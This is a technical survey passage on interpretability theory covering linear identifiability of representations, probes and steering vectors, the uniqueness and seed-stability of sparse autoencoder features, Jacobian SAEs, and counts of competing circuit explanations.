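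Another familiar property is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the relevant subspace, two such vectors are parallel exactly when the log-odds between the tokens in one pair are a fixed multiple of those in the other, whatever the preceding text. This property is shared too, but outside the subspace the vectors can point anywhere. Marconato and colleagues find it surprising that researchers often see parallel vectors after applying principal component analysis to whole representations, since large unused components would hide them. They suggest that the rank condition may hold in these models, or that training may favour models with small unused components.

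### What a probe or a steering vector can mean

In the three-token example, a probe for "yes" against "no" needs weights (1, −1) in the first model and (1, 0) in the second. The two models make identical predictions, but the variable is spread over two neurons in the first and sits on a single neuron in the second. Linear identifiability therefore gives no reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. If they are, something else must explain it, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or a sparsity penalty like the one in sparse autoencoders.

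A steering vector is a vector added to a representation to change the model's output. When we move from the first model to the second, probe weights a become Aᵀa, but a steering vector v becomes A⁻¹v. A common shortcut is to steer with the probe's own weights, which has different effects in equivalent models. Adding (1, −1) in the first model raises the log-odds of "yes" against "maybe" by 1 and lowers the log-odds of "no" against "maybe" by 1. Adding (1, 0) in the second model also raises the log-odds of "yes" against "maybe" by 1, but leaves the log-odds of "no" against "maybe" unchanged. Angles between concept directions also depend on A, so models with equal predictions can have different cosine similarities.

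Steering at earlier layers has a further ambiguity. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations at some layer. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two steering vectors have the same first-order effect on the logits if J maps their difference to zero. If J has rank r and there are d activations, the vectors equivalent to a given one form a space of dimension d − r. This count applies to a single text, and a difference that has no effect on one text may affect another, so testing a vector on varied texts reduces the ambiguity.

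How well a probe works also depends on how one defines the variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts an experiment with a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. If we code each variable as 1 or −1, a stone's colour is the product of its ownership (current player or opponent) and whose turn it is. A representation linear in ownership is therefore not linear in colour, although it may contain all the information needed to work out both.

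A successful linear probe may reveal little about the effects of training, because linear probes can also read many variables from random features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares trained networks with such features. Small samples cause a similar problem when comparing networks. If two networks each give 500 texts linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some linear map takes one set exactly onto the other, whatever the vectors represent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that this can make claims of convergence between models nearly trivial.

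### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that low training loss does not in general guarantee that representations are close to linearly related. They measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each token by its probability and is zero when two distributions are equal.

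The difficulty comes from unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" the probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001. The KL divergence is only 0.0017, but the log-odds of "no" against "maybe" are 0 in the first model and 2.9 in the second. In this three-token example, those log-odds are one coordinate of the representation. If the difference between the models' log-odds varies irregularly from text to text, no linear map can relate the two representations.

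For their proof, Nielsen and colleagues gave all token vectors the same length ρ, then built a second model by swapping the positions of the token vectors, along with the representations of the texts they follow. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same token for each text, but their representations are still arranged differently. When ρ rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

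They saw a similar exchange in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in another it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Because the KL divergence between these classifiers was about 1.1, they illustrate that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical output distributions can. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

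*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how close two models are by the root-mean-square difference between their logits, after subtracting each model's average logit for the text. Since the logits are linear in the representation, close logits guarantee that the two models' representations are nearly linearly related, unless the logits barely vary along some direction.

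A small KL divergence bounds this distance only if no probability is too small. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On images with labelled attributes, students trained to match the teacher's logits kept the attributes linearly readable, while students trained with the usual KL objective largely did not. A useful probe found in a teacher may therefore have no equivalent in its student.

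All these results concern the final layer, whereas most interpretability work examines earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* extends its bound to earlier layers by treating the rest of the network as the decoder. If that decoder barely distorts small distances, the representations of separately trained networks nearly match up to a rotation, but this condition is hard to check directly. The paper also reports that applying linear ICA to pretrained models removed much of the remaining linear ambiguity between training runs. The axes then match more closely across runs, but they need not correspond to variables in the world.

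### When labels reveal latent variables

The proof for two models can also relate a model to the world if the true process replaces the second model. Suppose the log-odds of the labels are linear functions of the true latent vector z. A classifier with the lowest possible loss reproduces these log-odds, so under the rank condition its representation is a linear function of z.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe a process with this property. The latent vectors lie on a sphere, and each class c has a central vector v_c. Within a class, the density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tightly the class clusters around its centre. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

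log p(c | z) − log p(c₀ | z) = κ(v_c − v_c₀)·z.

With enough well-spread classes, the classifier recovers z up to a linear map. As in the earlier results that use labels, the observation map only has to be one-to-one.

Reizinger and colleagues conclude that almost any classification task is enough to recover the latent variables linearly, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumption about the classes. If Gaussian classes differed in their spread as well as their centres, the log-odds would contain squares of the latent variables, and the best classifier would have to represent those squares. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes directly that the log-odds are linear in z, and its theorem covers only the part of z that affects the labels. For example, a classifier would not need to represent the lamp's brightness if no label depended on it.

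In simulations with 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.998 for five latent variables, 0.97 for ten and 0.82 for twenty. With five latent variables and very tight clusters, R² fell to about 0.66. On rendered images from Shapes3D, a linear readout from a network trained to classify object shape correlated at 0.99 with object size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the pixels. On photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation with vertical position was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the pixels. Linear readouts from standard ImageNet classifiers also predicted most annotated factors better than chance, although some factors, such as brightness, could be decoded from untrained networks too.

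### Concepts behind the next token

Text seems to call for discrete latent variables, such as topic, tense or sentiment. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a configuration c of such concepts generates both the text x and the next token y, which are independent given c. Bayes' rule then gives, for every configuration,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

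Averaging over c with weights p(c | y), and subtracting the same expression for y₀, gives the difference of logits on the left. Solving for the representation as before gives

r(x) = A·[log p(c | x)] + b − remainder,

where the bracket lists the log-probabilities of all configurations given the text, and the remainder comes from the terms log p(c | x, y). If the remainder is negligible, the representation is a linear function of what the text reveals about the concepts. This would explain why linear probes and steering vectors work.

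Liu and colleagues make the remainder small by assuming that the text and next token together nearly determine c, and that the chosen tokens barely change the distribution of concepts. They also assume that log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ for every c, where δ tends to zero.

This last assumption undermines the result. By the identity above, the difference between these two terms is the log-odds of y against y₀ given c, minus the same log-odds given x. For a fixed c, the log-odds given c do not depend on the text, so the log-odds given x can vary by at most 2δ between texts. As δ shrinks, r(x) becomes constant. For example, the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" would need to be nearly the same in a text about France as in a text about Italy. Liu and colleagues say the assumption applies only to configurations relevant to the text, but the problem remains for any two texts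 that share a relevant configuration.

Even without the remainder, r(x) would not always be enough to recover the concepts. Twenty-seven binary concepts have 134 million configurations, and a representation with a few thousand coordinates can't in general determine that many log-probabilities. The follow-up *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) instead approximates the representation as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. This involves only 54 log-probabilities, two for each concept.

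Liu and colleagues tested their theory on Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models with 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of two inputs that differed only in that concept, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. Each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to align with the difference between them, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

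### From mixtures to separate concepts

Separating the concepts requires more structure. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses the pattern of which classes affect which concepts. In its example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while those of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Learning again favors solutions with the fewest links, here between classes and concepts.

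The proof resembles the earlier one for sparse effects of actions, with classes in place of actions. The learned variable for one concept can depend on a second concept only if every class that affects the second also affects the first. The learned variable for "shell" can't depend on "ocean", because sharks involve the ocean but not shells. The learned variable for "ocean" may still depend on "shell", and "predator" and "sleek body" may mix. If the classes are varied enough, every concept that depends on the class can be recovered separately.

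The theorem requires derivatives with respect to the classes, so it treats them as continuous variables, although classes such as "shark" and "turtle" are discrete. It also assumes a version of the requirement on T*. Zheng, Xie and Zhang report supporting results on synthetic data and five real-world data sets.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which the distribution of text documents determines a hierarchy of discrete concepts, up to the labels of their states. The proof uses ranks and conditional independence to group observed variables by the latent variable they share. Because the result concerns only what the text determines, a network that predicts the text well could still mix those concepts in its internal representations.

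*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on token sequences generated by five independent hidden factors. After training, each factor had its own subspace, and these subspaces were nearly perpendicular. Eleven dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the activations, which is close to the number expected if the network represented the factors separately and far from the number expected for a joint representation. Making the same predictions doesn't require the subspaces to be nearly perpendicular, because a linear map of the final representation can change the angles between them without changing any probability. The angles must therefore come from how training selects among models that make the same predictions.

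## Reading the internal variables of a trained network: sparse features and sparse dependencies

Two language models can make the same predictions but distribute the same information differently across their coordinates. Identifying the variables inside a network therefore requires an assumption that singles out particular directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that each activation vector combines only a few directions from a large set.

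### A sparse autoencoder as a dictionary

An SAE takes a vector h of d activations and computes a code z with F entries, called features, where F is usually much larger than d. It then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = Dz + b,

where D has d rows and F columns. The columns are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some SAEs do this with an L1 penalty on z. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries.

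The features are the latent variables and the activations are the observations. The observation map is linear, so its Jacobian is D at every point, and D usually has no zeros. An SAE therefore relies on few features being active at once, not on dependency sparsity. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. In the photograph, the ball always has a position and the lamp always has a brightness, so both variables are usually nonzero, even if the ball affects few pixels. If each photograph instead showed three out of a thousand possible objects, few features would be active in each photograph, even if every object could appear anywhere in the frame.

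An SAE does not need individual neurons to be meaningful, which is a clear advantage of using sparse activations inside a network. Rotating the activation vector changes the footprints, but it leaves z unchanged and only rotates the columns of D. The SAE's weakness is its linear decoder. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a linear dictionary can capture the nonlinear structure of large networks.

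### When a dictionary is unique

With more features than activations, D can't be one-to-one on all codes, but it can be one-to-one on sparse ones. The spark condition requires that z = z′ whenever Dz = Dz′ and neither code has more than k nonzero entries. Equivalently, every 2k columns of D must be linearly independent, which is possible only if 2k is at most d.

Suppose there are two activations and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The condition holds if only one feature is active at a time. It fails if two can be active, because the vector (1, 1) could then be the third feature alone or the sum of the first two.

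Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, under the spark condition, enough varied data also determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns. The proof is short when each data vector has one active feature. The data then lie on F different lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data needs a column on every line, so it has exactly one on each.

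When each data point has two active features, the data fill planes. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, so a single plane does not determine its two features. But the plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in one line, which is the direction of feature 1. This resembles the intersection condition, with sets of active features in place of observed variables. Two features that are always active together cannot be separated.

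The theorem requires an unrealistic amount of data. One version needs k + 1 random vectors for every possible set of k active features, and an SAE with 16,384 features and k = 64 has more than 10¹⁸⁰ such sets. The result in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) needs far fewer sets, and also allows for noise and for a dictionary that is larger than necessary.

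Checking the spark condition on a trained SAE is also impractical, because computing the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue indirectly in *Position* that the condition holds if encoding Dz always returns z, since two sparse codes with the same Dz must then be equal. But this requires the encoder to recover every k-sparse code, while training only encourages it to recover codes that occur in the data.

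In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) restrict the requirement to combinations that occur in the data. For any two observed sets of active features, D must roughly preserve the length of codes that use features from both. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this and reconstruct the data almost perfectly have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, provided the active sets and feature strengths vary enough. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough for stable codes. In the three-feature example, two SAEs could share the dictionary and still encode (1, 1) differently.

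### Do different training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity, once between encoder vectors and once between decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

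SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one SAE. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Many unshared features had convincing explanations, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss, and recommend treating SAE features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses.

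Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it. They compare two dictionaries using the MCC, with cosine similarity in place of correlation, and find a value of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 cutoff.

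In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The table compares several kinds of SAE with similar numbers of active features.

| SAE | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of other runs | Features in at least 95% |
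|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 version was the most repeatable and the least accurate at reconstruction. But on synthetic data, with eight observed variables generated from 16 known features, three active at a time, Song and colleagues found that the TopK SAE recovered the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the L1 version. Repeatability on real activations therefore does not prove accuracy, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

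With more data, the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. However, removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces. They reproduced this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails when two or more features can be active. The result resembles block identifiability, because the runs recover the same plane but different directions within it.

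Some concepts may have no separate directions to recover. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that many concepts form curves or surfaces in activation space. An SAE can represent a curve with a few features whose span contains it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. If the curve is a circle, nothing determines where the first stretch should begin.

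### Penalising dependencies between features

An SAE describes what a layer represents but not how the next layer uses it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the input of an MLP, the feedforward part of a transformer layer, and another on its output. Entry (i, j) of their Jacobian is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j. The training loss is the sum of both reconstruction errors and

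(λ/k²)·Σ|Jᵢⱼ|,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Low values of the penalty mean that each output feature depends strongly on only a few input features.

Computing this Jacobian directly would be hopeless. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens per batch, it has about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side for any one token, so k² entries are enough, or 1,024 for k = 32. For a standard MLP, the chain rule gives these entries as

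J = E·W₂·diag(φ′)·W₁·D,

where D contains the active columns of the input dictionary, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, φ′ contains the slopes of its activation function, and E contains the active rows of the output encoder. This takes three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes in one test, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality at a suitable λ. Automatic interpretability scores hardly changed. The entries became small but not exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that few entries exceed a threshold.

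An input feature with a small derivative could still have a large effect on an output feature when it changes by a larger amount. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input feature, whose typical value was 2.5, and recorded the change in an output feature. The derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of input and output features.

They also trained the SAEs on a transformer with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser for the trained transformer, with or without the penalty, and the penalty had a larger effect on the trained transformer. Training the transformer therefore seems to produce some of the sparsity, which the SAEs then reveal.

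This does not make the features identifiable by the earlier theorems, because those theorems count the effects of latent variables on fixed observations, while here the SAEs learn the variables on both sides. If any coordinates were allowed on both sides, the singular value decomposition would give every linear layer a diagonal Jacobian, whatever the meaningful features were. The sparsity of the activations has to rule out such solutions.

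### Shared and private thoughts

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply dependency sparsity to several language models, or agents, working on the same question. They join the agents' hidden states into one vector H and assume that H = f(Z), where the latent variables Z are "thoughts". A thought is shared by two agents if it affects the hidden states of both, and private if it affects only one. For example, both agents might consider speed when choosing how to reach an airport, but only one might consider luggage.

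Which agents a thought affects does not depend on the coordinates used inside each agent, so it is more meaningful than which individual neurons the thought affects. The paper states that, under the span condition with its requirement on T* and a limit on the number of nonzero Jacobian entries, the learner recovers which thoughts affect which parts of the hidden states. Under the same conditions, it also separates shared thoughts from private ones, and each agent's private thoughts from all of the other agent's thoughts.

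The third result fails for the same reason as the symmetric-difference clause in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*. If the two observations in the cubic example are the two agents' states, then z₁ is shared and z₂ is private to the second agent. But the rival model's "private" variable mixes z₁ and z₂. The containment rule still supports the result on shared thoughts.

Zheng and colleagues train an autoencoder on the joint state with an L1 penalty on the Jacobian. A small network turns the thoughts relevant to each agent into a vector placed before that agent's next input. In synthetic tests, the autoencoder separated shared from private variables only when trained with the penalty.

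Three agents then debated mathematics problems over two rounds. With Qwen 3-1.7B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 93.0%, compared with 75.8% for a method that fine-tunes the agents and 43.6% for a single answer. The method beat fine-tuning in nine of ten comparisons across five models and two benchmarks. These gains show that the extra channel is useful, but not that it carries the agents' true latent variables, which are unknown. The main comparison did not include a version of the system without the Jacobian penalty, so the gains could come from exchanging any compressed form of the hidden states.

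### Many explanations of one small network

Even complete access to a network may not show how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked whether standard interpretability criteria would select a single algorithm and a single location for it in the network.

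They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer after everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those values and checked that the network and the algorithm responded the same way. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

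The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. In the circuit search, the median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training the network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, much as extra tasks reduce the mixing of latent variables. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

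These counts treat the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, and Méloux and colleagues accept this pragmatic view as one option. The finding matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

### More features than dimensions

If the 4,096 features of an SAE on Pythia-160M could all vary separately, the Jacobian of the map to the model's 768 activations could not have full column rank, so the nonlinear sparsity theorems would not apply.

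Sparse activations avoid the problem because they confine the codes to many k-dimensional pieces, one for each set of k active features, and the map can have full column rank on each piece. The nonlinear theorems could then apply to each piece separately, but they would not show how the variables on different pieces correspond. Linear dictionary learning connects the pieces by assuming that a feature has the same direction wherever it is active. If the direction changes with context, a sparse autoencoder may need several features for one concept.

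### An unknown number of features

Most of the uniqueness theorems also assume that the learner knows the number of latent variables, which nobody knows for a language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studies what happens when the learner assumes the wrong number. Suppose M features generate every activation vector exactly, with at most K active at once. If the features' strengths vary enough, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the same vectors with fewer active features, and any well-behaved dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

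They also prove that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features, if no feature always accompanies another. With features ranked from most to least common, the guarantee covers those whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's size. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², the number of features covered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of size 4,096, that number is 64 times an unknown constant.

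Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results fit the theory, although we can't tell from the theory what the unmatched directions are.

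Hierarchies leave a further ambiguity. Suppose a "jazz" feature is active only when a "music" feature is. With strengths z_j and z_m and directions a_j and a_m,

z_m·a_m + z_j·a_j = (z_m + λz_j)·a_m + z_j·(a_j − λa_m)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use the same number of active features, and each feature is active on the same texts, but the "jazz" direction on the right has some "music" subtracted from it. This is the counterpart of nested footprints, where mixing in one direction adds no dependencies. Someone could detect jazz correctly with the learned feature and still weaken the music concept when steering with it.

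### Discrete concepts

Proofs that use the Jacobian need latent variables that vary continuously, but some variables, such as whether a text is in French, are binary. Dictionary learning does not differentiate with respect to the features, but its uniqueness theorems still need the features' strengths to vary. Suppose "French" and "legal" are each either absent or present with strength 1. The possible activation vectors are then 0, a_F, a_L and a_F + a_L. A dictionary with one direction each for French non-legal texts, legal non-French texts and French legal texts describes every vector with at most one active feature, while the true dictionary needs two for French legal texts. The three-direction dictionary is therefore sparser, but it has no single feature for "French" or for "legal".

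The number of combinations limits this problem, because a dictionary of limited size cannot have a feature for every combination. Gerasimov and colleagues planted features that all had strength 1, with eight active at a time, and the SAEs still recovered those outside the shared plane.

### Cancellation inside a network

An SAE's decoder has a constant Jacobian, so the span condition fails for any activation that depends on two or more features. The spark condition replaces it and ensures that different sparse combinations of features give different vectors. Language models seem to contain groups of features that lie in a shared plane, which violates the spark condition.

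A nonlinear method would need derivatives that vary. Farnik and colleagues found that most output features depended linearly on each active input feature. This makes the derivatives easy to interpret, but changing one input feature alone then leaves the output's derivative with respect to it nearly constant. The variation needed to rule out cancellation would have to come from changes in the other features, and one would have to measure whether it is large enough.

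### Reaching the sparsest solution

Uniqueness theorems describe an ideal solution that training may not reach. If a unique best dictionary exists and two training runs produce different dictionaries, at least one of them didn't reach it.

Nelson and colleagues measured this gap with planted data and with Pythia-160M. Starting from a TopK SAE, they first allowed negative feature values, then added a penalty that discourages similar directions among features that occur together, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times. Overlap in the table is the number of features active in both of two runs, divided by the number active in either.

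| SAE | Planted data: error | Planted data: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| With penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

The planted data had an exact sparse solution, but only the five-step encoder came close to it. On Pythia, the SAE with this encoder had the lowest error but the least repeatable codes. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may have no exact description using 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. Many different approximations could then be about equally good, and better optimisation would not make different runs produce the same codes.

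### What a practitioner can check

The easiest check is to train several SAEs with different seeds and compare them up to the ambiguity that the theory allows. Individual features are matched regardless of order and scale, and both their directions and their codes are compared. If some features do not match, the subspaces they span may still agree. If they do, one can interpret the group as a whole without interpreting each feature separately.

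A network with random weights is a useful baseline. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends reporting stability across seeds and the shares of features that are duplicates or never active.

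Learning what a feature means requires intervening on it, since agreement between seeds does not reveal this. The survey lists three tests, which for a feature labelled "French" would be whether removing it stops the model from writing French, whether activating it alone makes the model write French, and whether anything else changes. A feature can fail the first test simply because other features carry the same information. The third test can detect the kind of mixing in the jazz example, where a feature is active on the right texts but has side effects when changed. Passing all three tests shows that a feature is useful for control, but other explanations may pass as well, as the XOR network illustrates.

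The only direct test of recovery is to compare the learned features with known ones, using either artificial activations generated from known features or real texts with known labels. Peng and colleagues used the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species, and found that the largest SAEs recovered both broad and narrow categories best. Tests on artificial data should include the likely causes of failure, such as features in a shared plane, features that imply one another, and a dictionary of the wrong size, because independent random directions are much easier to recover than the features of a language model.
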